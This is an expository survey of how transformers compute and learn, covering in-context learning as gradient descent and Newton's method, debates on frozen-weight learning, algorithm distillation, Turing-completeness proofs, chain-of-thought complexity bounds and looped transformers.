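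½ × [2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (1, 1)] = (3.5, 2.5)

and the prediction for (2, 1) is 3.5 × 2 + 2.5 × 1 = 9.5.

The attention layer gets the same number without computing any coefficients. Its query is the new input, its keys are the example inputs and its values are the example outputs. The scores are (1, 0)·(2, 1) = 2 and (1, 1)·(2, 1) = 3, so the layer's result is

½ × (2 × 2 + 5 × 3) = 9.5

The two calculations always agree, because they add up the same products in a different order.

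The layer also updates the examples. At the first example's position, it subtracts the new prediction, 3.5, from the output, 2, which leaves −1.5. At the second, it leaves 5 − 6 = −1. A second layer applies the same scores to these remainders and gets ½ × (−1.5 × 2 − 1 × 3) = −3, which corrects the prediction from 9.5 to 6.5. Two steps of gradient descent also give 6.5, but the network reaches it by changing the data while its weights stay fixed.

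*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that a transformer needs particular weights to implement such an algorithm, and that training might not find them. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this by training a single layer of linear attention on random problems with ten inputs and ten examples. Its predictions nearly matched those of one gradient step with the best step size. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched those they had constructed by hand, and averaging the two sets of weights left the error unchanged. The layer and the gradient step got worse by the same amount on inputs outside the training range.

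Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent run for as many steps as they had layers. They also transformed the inputs at each layer, which helps when the data vary much more in some directions than in others. Networks with ordinary softmax attention matched gradient descent less closely. When each input and its output were separate tokens, as they would be in a text, two layers performed only one step of gradient descent, apparently because the first layer had to combine each output with its input. Von Oswald and colleagues say that their findings cover only small transformers and simple regression problems.

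### Many gradient steps in a few layers

Plain gradient descent can be slow because the number of steps it needs grows in proportion to the condition number, which compares how much the data vary in their most and least variable directions. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* whether trained transformers use a faster method.

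If X is the table of example inputs and y the list of outputs, the least-squares coefficients are S⁻¹Xᵀy, where S = XᵀX. The hard part is the inverse of S. Iterative Newton's method starts with a rough guess M and repeatedly replaces it with

2M − MSM

Newton's method computes an inverse using only multiplication and subtraction, and it also works on single numbers. To find the inverse of 4, for example, one can start from 0.1 and get 0.16, 0.2176, 0.2458 and 0.2499. The relative error falls from 0.6 to 0.36, 0.13, 0.017 and 0.0003, each the square of the one before. Gradient descent multiplies the error by a fixed factor at every step. With a factor of 0.6, it takes 15 steps from the same start to match four steps of Newton's method.

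The same relationship holds for the example with two coefficients. If the first guess for M is the identity matrix times ½, k Newton iterations give exactly the same prediction as 2^k gradient steps:

| Gradient steps | Newton iterations | Prediction (right answer: 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 7.06 |
| 8 | 3 | 7.05 |
| 16 | 4 | 7.01 |
| 32 | 5 | 7.0003 |

Newton's method is therefore a shortcut of the same kind as combining swaps in pairs.

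Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer the way Garg and colleagues had. They then retrained only the final step that converts vectors into predictions, once for each layer, to see what the network would have answered at that depth. From layer 3 to layer 9, each additional layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The number of gradient steps needed to match the network grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers corresponded to hundreds of additional steps.

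Another test used data with a condition number of 100. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, too many for a 12-layer network to carry out one at a time. The transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, as it had on the easier data.

Fu and colleagues also constructed a transformer that carries out k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers. Three layers set up the first guess, five read out the answer, and each of the others performs one iteration. The length of its vectors grows in proportion to the number of coefficients. In experiments with 20 coefficients, a trained network matched least squares with vectors of 32 or 64 entries, but not with shorter ones.

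The trained network gains about three iterations per layer instead of one, so it does not simply copy this construction. It also matched BFGS, another fast method, just as steadily. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that it approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The number of extra layers grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required.

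An LSTM trained on the same task did only about as well as five Newton iterations, and it fitted recent examples better than early ones. Fu and colleagues suspect that its limited memory held it back, even though it has more serial depth than the transformer on a long prompt.

### Whether language models learn this way

These networks trained only on regression problems, so they show what a transformer can learn to do, not what a language model does with a prompt. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) gives several reasons to doubt that the two are the same. Language models train on ordinary text, which rarely consists of neat pairs of inputs and outputs. The hand-built attention layer needs a factor of η/N, which depends on the number of examples, and nobody has explained how a language model would arrive at it. More than 99.99%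 of the entries in the layer's key and query matrices would also have to be zero, whereas those of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, have far fewer values near zero.

Changing the order of the examples is a more direct test. Gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of news classification in ten different orders, and its predictions changed. They also compared learning from the prompt with fine-tuning on the same examples and found that each changed the model's predictions in a different way.

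The comparison of zeros is the weakest of these arguments. Von Oswald and colleagues note that only certain products of the matrices have to match, and writing the vectors in different coordinates would fill in the zeros without changing what the layer computes. The dependence on order rules out exact equivalence with gradient descent over all the examples at once, but a model could still approximate a similar method or weight some examples more than others. Shen and colleagues themselves conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

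### Imitating a learner for millions of steps

Linear regression has one short list of unknowns, whereas a person learning a new field spends years building new concepts on earlier ones. In March 2026, AI safety researchers began a long dispute over whether a language model with frozen weights could do anything comparable.

The sceptics imagined a transformer learning to imitate another learner. It watches a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns by trial and error, improve at the Atari game Breakout over a million weight updates, and then has to continue the learning with its own weights frozen. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could infer the learning algorithm and run it. The sceptics argued that a real transformer has to reproduce in its activations what the Q-network does by changing its weights millions of times. They accepted von Oswald's result for a small number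 of updates, but thought that the only practical way to get the effect of millions is to carry them out.

In principle, a model that writes and rereads tokens can emulate any Turing machine, including one that runs a learning algorithm. The sceptics do not count this, because the model could follow the machine's rules without understanding anything the machine learned. The time required is a stronger reason to set this possibility aside. If the learner has a million weights and the model writes one token for each updated weight, updating every weight a million times would take 10^12 tokens, or more than 300 years at 100 tokens per second.

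Suppose we removed linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a language model's training data, then put several linear algebra textbooks into the prompt. The sceptics predict that the model could not answer hard questions that the books don't answer, or develop the subject further. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. If each concept takes several layers to work out from the text, the model runs out of layers before it reaches the advanced ones. A student would spend weeks on the early chapters until they became easy, but the model has to start again from the raw text in every forward pass.

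The sceptics also pointed out that AI companies spend billions on training data, and that models struggle with large private codebases unlike anything on the internet. Both facts fit their view, but also the weaker claim that learning from context is possible but less efficient than training. Their observation that models had not produced new mathematical concepts is weaker evidence since the AI-made proofs of autumn 2026.

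### Notes and stored activations

Defenders of language models replied that the model can understand the textbook over several passes. It can work out what a matrix is, write notes explaining it, and read those notes from the first layer onwards when it needs the idea again. The number of serial steps then grows with the length of the notes.

The sceptics answered that such notes are only more text. They argued that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that the model would also have to understand its own notes in a single pass. The two sides were left disagreeing about whether any text could let a model that has never encountered linear algebra use eigenvectors within one forward pass.

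Some explanations shorten the chain of concepts. A textbook may define eigenvectors in terms of matrices and matrices in terms of linear maps. A note could instead describe an eigenvector as an arrow that a rule stretches or shrinks without turning. Understanding that description does not require the earlier definitions, just as carry-lookahead formulas compute each carry without first computing the earlier ones. But those formulas get longer as the chain grows, and explanations probably would too. Proving new theorems with a term also requires much more than knowing what it means.

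Another reply was that stored activations, meaning the keys and values from earlier positions, can do the work of updated weights. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) explains the mathematics behind this idea. Suppose that gradient descent changes a layer's weight matrix from W to W + e_1x_1ᵀ + ... + e_Nx_Nᵀ, where the x's are the inputs it trained on and the e's are the corrections. For a new input q, the updated layer gives

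Wq + e_1 (x_1·q) + ... + e_N (x_N·q)

The added part is linear attention, with the x's as keys and the e's as values. Storing keys and values is therefore equivalent to updating the weights of a single linear layer. Ordinary transformers use softmax attention, so the equivalent layer has to transform its inputs first.

This shows that activations can store what a weight update would store, but not that they are available at the layers where they are needed. Results from late layers cannot reach the early layers of later positions, so the entries available to the first few layers contain little more than the individual tokens. A weight update can change the first layer, so the model can use what it has learned from that layer onward when it learns the next concept. Stored activations cannot do this unless the model writes out tokens.

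Context does have one advantage over weights. Attention can use a definition in the prompt at any depth, because the definition has a vector at every layer, whereas a fact in the weights helps only at the layers that store it.

The defenders conceded that current models are bad at building new concepts in this way. They thought that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could teach it to write notes suited to its own early layers and to try another explanation when one fails. They also doubted that most research requires so many new concepts, each built on the last, since training already supplies the established ones. The sceptics replied that when models work for hours on an unfamiliar program, they show only that they can recombine known ideas. On that view, success at long tasks would be evidence against the sceptics only if the tasks needed concepts absent from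 the training data.

### How much learning fits into D layers

One participant in the dispute blamed the transformer architecture rather than imitation. They argued that a transformer with D layers can take at most O(D) steps of gradient descent in a forward pass, meaning that the number of steps grows at most in proportion to D. If so, no training method could overcome the limit, and only a different architecture would help.

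Fu and colleagues' experiment contradicts this claim, taken literally. Their 12-layer transformer solved problems on which gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. The claim holds for a network that takes those steps one after another, but a network can reach the same answer without doing so.

Linear regression allows such a shortcut because every gradient step multiplies the remaining error in the coefficients by the same matrix, I − (η/N)S. A thousand steps multiply it by the thousandth power of that matrix, which repeated squaring can compute in about ten rounds. In a deep network, the effect of each training step depends on the current weights in a complicated way, so there is no single matrix to square. A million such steps look more like hashing a password a million times than like tracking a million swaps. No shortcut is known, though nobody has proved that one is impossible.

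The pessimistic conclusion is therefore probably right about copying a deep Q-network's progress exactly. Performing the task equally well is a weaker requirement. Garg and colleagues' transformer matched, in one pass, a small neural network trained on the same examples, and it did not need to reproduce that network's training step by step. Whether anything similar is possible for a game like Breakout depends on how many of the million updates a better learner could skip.

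The participant who proposed the O(D) limit thought a recurrent state might remove it. The sceptics agreed that a recurrent network with a state of a billion numbers could in principle imitate a billion changing weights, but they doubted that training would find such a solution or that it would run with a reasonable amount of compute.

### Training on recorded learning histories

Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind had already tried to train a transformer to imitate a learner in 2022, using a method they called algorithm distillation. They recorded many histories of agents learning by trial and error, from their first attempts to expert play, and trained the transformer to predict each next action from what came before. They then froze its weights and gave it new tasks, and its performance improved from one attempt to the next.

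In one of these tasks, the agent walks around a dark room and is rewarded for reaching an invisible goal. New tasks differ only in where the goal is. The sceptics objected that the transformer can do well by learning to try different places and return to the one that gave a reward. This strategy is useful in dark rooms, but it is much less than a general learning algorithm.

Later researchers used more varied tasks. In 2023, Louis Kirsch and colleagues trained a transformer on the learning history of an agent on a single task, but scrambled the observations and actions in many ways so that the network could not rely on their usual meaning. They reported that it could then learn different control tasks from context. The more recent OmniRL trained on randomly generated decision problems and adapted to standard test problems of other kinds, though it did no better than good agents trained specifically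 for those problems. It handles only problems with a limited list of situations and actions.

The argument over Kirsch's results was about whether the transformer had discovered anything new. One graph seemed to show the transformer overtaking the agent it had learned from. The defender who cited the graph later conceded that it covered only the early part of that agent's training, so the transformer had probably seen much better play than the graph showed. Someone who watches a friend take twenty attempts to find a winning trick can then win quickly without having become any better at finding tricks.

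The sceptics proposed a cleaner test. Researchers would stop recording the teacher well before it finished improving, train the transformer on the shortened history, and see whether it went on to beat the best play it had seen in that task. The sceptics knew of no experiment in which a student had done this by finding a strategy its teacher never used.

One participant tried something similar on a much simpler problem, choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. An LSTM that had learned to imitate a standard method for 50 rounds continued to learn correctly up to round 100. The learner only has to remember how often it has tried each machine and what it won, so the result is weak evidence about games in which new skills build on old ones.

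The regression networks are better evidence that frozen weights can contain a real learning algorithm. They have no teacher whose solution they could copy, and they find coefficients they never saw in training. But they learn only one kind of rule, and nothing they work out in one prompt helps them learn a harder kind in the next.

### A model that has never seen a computer program

An experiment from April 2026 resembles the linear algebra thought experiment, except that the missing subject is programming. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a language model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, which contains no computer code. The text does contain linear algebra, which mathematicians developed in the nineteenth century, so the experiment cannot settle the original question.

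Levine and colleagues put randomly chosen Python functions into the prompt as examples, then asked for new functions from HumanEval, a standard programming test. They tested models of several sizes, each paired with a modern model trained on web text. According to *talkie 13b*, the project's model page, the largest model's modern counterpart has the same architecture and was trained with the same amount of computation.

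Given 100 attempts at each problem, the historical models solved some problems, but far fewer than the modern models did. Every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. The model wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues suggest that it understood the idea of an inverse function, which it could have learned from old mathematics books.

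So far these results fit the sceptics' prediction. The historical models could use a new notation to express concepts they had already learned, but showed no sign of building programs on concepts learned from the prompt. However, their scores rose slowly and steadily with size, and the largest is small by the standards of 2026. The prompts contained examples of code but no textbook explaining it. Poor scans of old texts also held back the historical models. In separate experiments, training on raw machine transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on human ones, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

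Keeping a subject out of the training data is also hard. Despite filtering, the 13-billion-weight model had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes two ways to look for such leaks, using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. One is to measure the probability a model assigns to a description of an event, and the other is to question the model about the event directly. A test of linear algebra would need similar checks for matrices and everything that depends on them.

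An experiment on a larger model whose training data completely omitted the subject could show which side is right. Researchers would give the model the textbooks and compare its answers when it has to reply immediately, when it can write notes of any length first, and after fine-tuning on the same books. If the model could answer the hard questions only after fine-tuning, the sceptics would have strong evidence that new concepts have to enter the weights. If writing long notes worked nearly as well, the number of layers would not be the barrier the sceptics describe.

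## Letting the model write down its steps: Turing-completeness proofs and what training adds

Theorists have proved that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if it can write and reread unlimited notes. In nearly all of these proofs, though, a person chose the weights, so they don't show whether training would find such weights.

### A tape inside a number

In the oldest proof of this kind, from the early 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that a recurrent network of fixed size can simulate any Turing machine by keeping the whole tape in a few numbers of its internal state. The tape to the left of the machine's head becomes one stack of symbols, with the nearest symbol on top, and the tape to the right becomes another. The network stores each stack of bits as a base-4 fraction, where the digit 1 stands for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1.

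A stack with a 1 on top and a 0 below it is therefore encoded as 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. To read the top symbol, the network computes 4 × 0.8125 − 2 = 1.25 and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, which gives 1. To remove that symbol, it computes 4 × 0.8125 − 3 = 0.25, the code for a stack that holds only a 0. To add a symbol, it divides the current number by 4 and then adds 1/4 for a 0 or 3/4 for a 1.

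Each symbol takes two bits, so a 64-bit number can hold 32 symbols, and a tape of a million symbols needs two million bits. Wei, Chen and Ma (2021), in *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, object that unlimited precision makes an architecture look more powerful than it is. A recurrent network with fixed width and precision has a fixed amount of memory, so it cannot simulate every Turing machine.

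Writing out its steps does not make a recurrent network with fixed precision Turing complete. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2024) proved that such a network with a chain of thought is equivalent to a finite automaton that chooses its moves at random. The network reads each of its own tokens once, just after writing it, so it has to keep anything it will need later in its state. A transformer does not have this restriction, because attention lets it look back at any earlier token.

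### One token for each step of the machine

Jorge Pérez and colleagues based a proof on this ability in 2019. Chiang, Rawski and colleagues explain the proof in their lecture slides *Transformers and Turing Machines* (2024), using a machine that decides whether the number of 1s on its tape is a power of two. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token that records the machine's new state, the symbol the machine writes and the direction its head moves. No token contains the tape, so before every step the transformer has to work out where the head is and what symbol is there.

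Suppose that the input is 11, in cells 0 and 1. The first three steps are:

| Step | Head is at | Symbol there | Token that the transformer writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell 0 | 1, from the input | state 2, write a blank, move right |
| 2 | cell 1 | 1, from the input | state 3, write x, move right |
| 3 | cell 2 | blank, past the end of the input | state 5, write a blank, move left |

For the fourth step, the network adds up the moves so far. Their sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the machine's head is back at cell 1. (Attention with equal weights gives the average of the moves, and a later layer turns the average into the sum.) The input has a 1 in this cell, but the machine overwrote it in step 2, so the network must find the latest token that wrote there. If the head is at cell h and step j wrote to cell c_j, the attention score of step j is

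2h × c_j − c_j² + a small bonus for later steps

With h = 1, the three steps score 0, 1 and 0 before the bonus, so attention picks step 2 and retrieves the x. In general, the first two terms equal h² − (h − c_j)², so a step that wrote to the right cell scores at least 1 higher than a step that wrote to any other. The bonus is never more than ½, so it matters only when the machine has written to the same cell more than once. Once attention has retrieved the x, the feed-forward part looks up the machine's rule for state 5 and symbol x, which is to write x again and move left. If no earlier step had written to the cell, the network would have taken the symbol from the input.

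The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The precision of the numbers grows with the length of the run, because the network has to tell more and more positions apart.
- The vector for position i contains the numbers i, i² and 1/(i + 1).
- Attention is hard, and averages the top positions if there is a tie.
- The transformer can write any number of tokens and reread all of them.

Existing models violate the last assumption most obviously. A model with a context window of a million tokens could simulate a machine for at most a million steps in this way.

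Other proofs have different requirements. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2020 by having a transformer imitate Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent network, which again requires bits in proportion to the length of the tape. Merrill and Sabharwal adapted Pérez's method to the kind of transformer that language models use, with changes to its masking and normalization.

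### Replacing the tape with counters

Real transformers use softmax attention, which never ignores the other positions completely. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, removed the assumption of hard attention by simulating a counter machine, which has no tape, only a few whole numbers that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Marvin Minsky proved in 1961 that such machines are Turing complete. Counting suits softmax attention well, and a C-RASP program can find a counter's current value by counting how often each kind of step appears in the text so far.

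Parity, for example, has no single-pass C-RASP program, but a C-RASP program that writes down steps can compute it. The program compares the number of 1s with twice the number of tokens it has written. It writes another token while the number of 1s is larger, and accepts if the two become equal. With four 1s, it writes two tokens and accepts, because 4 − 2 × 2 = 0. With five, the difference goes from 5 to 3 to 1 to −1 without reaching zero, so the program rejects the string.

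Counters do not record the order of the input symbols, so this method alone cannot recognise palindromes, for example. Jiang and colleagues fixed this with a relative position encoding, which changes an attention score depending on the two positions involved. The transformer first writes filler tokens until the length of the text, written in binary, encodes the input. For an input of 30 symbols, the text has to grow to at least 2^31 tokens, about two billion, before the real computation starts.

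Jiang and colleagues also keep the unusual step of multiplying the attention scores by log n, where n is the number of positions. If one position among 1,000 has a score 2 higher than each of the others, it normally gets e²/(e² + 999), or 0.7% of the attention, as in Hahn's example for parity. With the extra factor, it gets 1000²/(1000² + 999), or 99.9%, and its share keeps rising as the text gets longer.

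Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, studied transformers without this factor, which have bounded attention scores and generate text from left to right. Changing one token in an input of length n alters the output of an L-layer transformer by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, so long inputs that differ by one token produce almost the same scores, even if they need different answers. For many Turing machines, including one that evaluates arithmetic expressions, no such transformer can therefore be right by a fixed margin at every length. They also proved that if training ends at a random point in a continuous range of weights, the chance of getting a transformer that is right at every length is zero. This second result assumes that there are fewer than roughly √n allowed ways of writing the steps.

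The probability of zero applies to being right at every input length n. That requires one of the output settings to lie in an interval that shrinks to a single point as n grows, and a random number almost never lands on that point. For any fixed maximum length, the interval still has some width, so the result doesn't rule out a trained model that is right on every input anyone will give it.

Qiao and colleagues also proved that an agent with an external memory is Turing complete even with fixed precision, because the transformer only has to process a short piece of text at a time. In their experiment, simple code kept an arithmetic expression in memory while a language model chose the next operation and computed it. On expressions with 30 operators, three models were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate with this method than when they wrote out the solution in one go. These expressions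 are short, so the gain is better evidence for breaking a task into small calls than for a theorem about unlimited lengths.

### How many steps for which problems

Turing completeness requires unlimited steps, but a more useful result says what a limited number can achieve. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main theorems, by Merrill and Sabharwal and by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues. All but the first part of the first row assume precision that grows with log n, and the linear and polynomial rows assume hard attention:

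| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| About log n | Only problems in AC0 with fixed precision, or in TC0 with log n bits |
| About n | Every function that takes linear time, and nothing that takes a Turing machine more than about n² steps |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything that a Turing machine can compute |

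A logarithmic number of steps adds so little because the number of possible notes is only a fixed power of n. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^(c log₂ n) = n^(c log₂ V) different notes of length c log₂ n. A constant-depth circuit can check all of them in parallel and select the one in which every token is the one the network would write after the tokens before it.

A linear number of steps is enough for the game with five cups, because the model can write the coin's new position after each swap. That position depends only on the previous position and the current swap. Each step takes two simple lookups and a small table, so the depth limit on tracking five cups in a single pass no longer matters. Li and colleagues proved a similar result for circuits. A transformer can write the value of one gate per token, fetching each gate's inputs from earlier tokens, so T tokens are enough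 for a circuit with T gates, whatever its depth.

A transformer that writes a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time, because it can simulate a Turing machine one token at a time, and an ordinary computer can run the transformer once per token. Neither gains more than a polynomial factor over the other, but that factor can still make a computation impractically slow. If hashing a password repeatedly takes a billion operations and a model writes one token for each, it needs almost four months at 100 tokens per second.

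### How many examples it takes

None of these theorems involves training data. Wei and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, statistically meaningful approximation. A family of networks must contain a good approximation of the target, and fitting the family to a limited number of examples must find one. Specifically, the network with the lowest value of a suitable error measure on n random examples must, with 99% probability, have an error of at most ε on new examples.

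They proved that transformers meet this standard for Turing machines that stop within T steps. The number of examples needed grows polynomially with log T, the number of states and the number of symbols. Standard methods applied to the earlier constructions would have needed a number at least proportional to T. When T rises from a thousand to a million, log T only doubles.

The theorem assumes a learner that finds the best weights, however long the search takes. Wei and colleagues say that a rigorous analysis of that search is "unresolved even for simple two-layer nets", and the error measure in their proof is too hard to minimise directly. Their result shows that a shortage of data need not prevent a network from learning a Turing machine, but it doesn't show that training can find the right weights, which is the difficulty that stopped training from finding parity.

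In 2025, Nirmit Joshi and colleagues studied how much seeing the steps helps a learner. In their setting, one fixed rule produces each token from the earlier ones, and the answer is the T-th token it produces. If the training data contain only questions and answers, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to T. If the data include the whole chain, the number grows at most with the logarithm of T, because every chain contains T applications of the same rule.

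When the rule comes from a finite list, such as all settings of a network whose weights have a fixed number of bits, the number of examples needed does not depend on T, whether or not the learner sees the steps. Seeing the steps can still greatly reduce the computation needed to find the rule. For rules that compare a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold, Joshi and colleagues showed that a learner who sees the steps can find the rule efficiently, whereas learning from answers alone is intractable under standard assumptions.

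### Why visible steps make parity easy

For the string 10110, the running parity is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. If the training examples include this sequence, the network only has to learn that each token is the previous token, flipped if the next bit is 1. This function depends on two bits at any length, so its average sensitivity is 2 instead of n. Hahn and Rofin's lower bound on sharpness is then 2/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it is no longer an obstacle for long strings.

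Visible steps help even more when only a secret subset of the bits counts. Suppose there are 30 bits and the examples show the running parity of the secret ones. When bit 12 is 1, the running parity changes at that position if bit 12 is in the subset and stays the same otherwise. A single string therefore reveals, for every position that holds a 1, whether it belongs to the subset. After ten random strings, the chance that some position has never held a 1 is less than 3%. With answers alone, identifying the subset takes at least about 30 strings, even for a learner that doesn't depend on gradients.

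Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues described this difference more generally in 2024 with a quantity they call globality. It is roughly the smallest number of input tokens that, together with the overall count of each token, let a learner predict the answer even slightly better than chance. For the parity of k hidden bits, it is k. In their main example, the learner must tell whether 2n points are joined into one large ring or two rings of n. Any set of fewer than n links forms only pieces of chains, which look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least n.

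They conjectured that a transformer trained from random weights can make efficient progress only if the globality stays constant as the input grows, and proved a version of this under extra assumptions. In their experiments on the rings, training soon failed as n grew. This barrier is separate from the circuit classes, because parity has high globality even though it lies in TC0.

Abbe and colleagues then compared three uses of a scratchpad, their name for written steps. When the model could write anything and training scored only the answer, the barrier remained, because the network still had no signal about what to write. When training supplied useful steps, each with low globality, the barrier disappeared, but some of these models failed on longer inputs. The third version, an inductive scratchpad, makes each new state depend only on the question and the previous state, so the model learns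 one update rule and repeats it. On some arithmetic tasks, this model generalized to inputs up to six times as long as those in training.

Jiang and colleagues also found that transformers generalized well when the written steps followed a suitable rule. They trained the transformers from random weights on tasks such as recognising prime numbers, using counter machines for each task. When each number was written as a row of identical letters, networks trained on up to 100 letters were at least 99.7% accurate on rows of up to 300. On binary numbers, networks with the special position encoding were perfect. Those without it got 64% to 95% right at the training lengths and less than 1% on longer inputs.

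Language models start from a better position than networks with random weights because they have already trained on ordinary text, which contains many worked solutions. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without showing it any solutions during this training. Its score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it learned to write much longer chains of thought. This does not contradict Abbe and colleagues, because the rewards made useful steps more frequent, which was possible only because the model could already produce some by chance.

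### What a prompt can make a model do

The constructions so far use a separate transformer for each Turing machine, whereas people give one language model many different tasks. *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) constructs a single transformer that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The prompt contains a program for a machine with two tapes. Each instruction moves a head, writes a bit, or jumps to another instruction depending on whether the current bit is 0 or 1. The transformer writes down the program's steps as it executes them. A calculation that takes a Turing machine t steps needs at most about t log t tokens.

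The transformer cannot have memorised the functions, because it has a finite number of weights and there are infinitely many functions. The prompt cannot contain all the answers either, because it is finite and has to work for infinitely many inputs. The transformer is therefore a general-purpose computer by the Princeton notes' standard. But Qiu and colleagues designed its weights as an interpreter for their own programming language, and they assume hard attention and exact arithmetic. Their theorem does not imply that an existing language model could carry out any procedure if given the right English prompt.

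A later paper seems to prove nearly the opposite. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, call a sequence accessible if some prompt makes the model produce exactly that sequence. An abstract of the work at the ICML conference has the title *The Expressivity Limits of Transformers*. If vectors have d entries between −r and r, and the network cannot detect differences smaller than ε, then prompts of m vectors give access to at most

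(1 + 2r/ε)^(d × m)

sequences. The number of possible sequences of n tokens is V^n for a vocabulary of size V. Once n exceeds a certain multiple of m, almost all of them are inaccessible.

Meyer and colleagues tested this by freezing a language model and searching for up to five prompt vectors, not necessarily matching real tokens, that would make it output a chosen text. The success rate stayed high up to a certain text length, then fell sharply. That length grew in proportion to the number of vectors and was greater for passages from books than for random tokens. After refinements, the theoretical limit was between 5 and 11 times the measured one.

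This part of the result does not conflict with Turing completeness, because it applies to ordinary computers too. A laptop cannot print most long random strings from a short program. A deterministic program has at most one output for each input. With a vocabulary of V = 100,000 ordinary tokens, there are V^m prompts of length m and 100,000 times as many sequences of length m + 1, so at most one in 100,000 of those sequences is accessible from a prompt of length m. Qiu and colleagues' transformer avoids the problem because every computable output follows from a program and its input.

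The two papers conflict when prompts can be any length. Copying the input is a computable function, so Qiu and colleagues' transformer can copy strings of any length. Meyer and colleagues prove that if a transformer cannot tell apart prompts whose tokens have sufficiently similar distributions, it can be prompted to produce only a finite number of sequences in total. The results differ because Qiu and colleagues assume exact precision, while Meyer and colleagues assume limited precision.

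The second limit is too remote to matter for real models. The length at which it guarantees an inaccessible sequence is proportional to (1 + 4r/ε)^d, which is far more than 10^300 tokens for vectors of 1,000 entries. Meyer and colleagues illustrate the limit with models they trained to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens. The models failed abruptly on longer strings, but a limit beyond 10^300 tokens cannot explain that. The failure looks like ordinary trouble with length generalization, and the paper leaves a proper test of the theorem to future work.

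### Looping instead of writing

A looped model gains serial steps without writing them down. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues chose weights that make a transformer act as a small computer when its output is fed straight back in as input. The input sequence holds a program and its memory, and each pass through a constant number of layers executes one instruction. The program can call functions and branch on conditions.

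Fewer repetitions are enough for many tasks. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that repeating a block of layers about log n times lets a transformer simulate any finite-state machine on n inputs and decide whether two points in a graph are connected. The first result fits the method of combining swaps in pairs, because each repetition of the layers can carry out one round of combining.

In 2024, Ying Fan and colleagues trained small looped models on tasks including parity and addition, without showing them intermediate results. They did tell the model how many repetitions each training example needed, a number that grew with the example's length. This gave the model some information about the algorithm, but far less than a list of its steps would. The trained models generalized to longer inputs much better than ordinary transformers did.

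Jonas Geiping and colleagues scaled up the idea in 2025 with a language model of 3.5 billion weights, trained on 800 billion tokens. It has two layers at the start, two at the end, and a block of four in between that repeats. During training, the number of repetitions varied at random around an average of 32. With 32 repetitions, the model has 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers in sequence, more than twice as many as DeepSeek-V3. More repetitions improved its answers to school mathematics problems, while performance on easier tests stopped improving after a few repetitions.

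Later that year, Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues trained looped models called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, on 7.7 trillion tokens. The Ouro models matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion weights on many tests. In controlled experiments, looping made a network better at combining facts but did not increase the number it could store. One would expect this if looping lets a network use one copy of a fact or procedure at every depth.

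Neither experiment shows that a language model has learned to use its loop as a general-purpose computer. Looping also makes a model harder to oversee, because people cannot read what passes from one repetition to the next.

### A computer compiled into the weights

Turing machines are slow because they have to move along the tape to reach a distant symbol. Ordinary processors can jump to any memory address, and some recent constructions imitate them. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) gives each line of a program its own group of attention heads. All the groups fetch their data in parallel, and the feed-forward layers then execute the instruction. A longer program therefore needs a wider network. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) comes with software that translates between programs and transformers of a certain type. The number of written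 tokens grows in proportion to the program's running time multiplied by the number of bits in a memory word.

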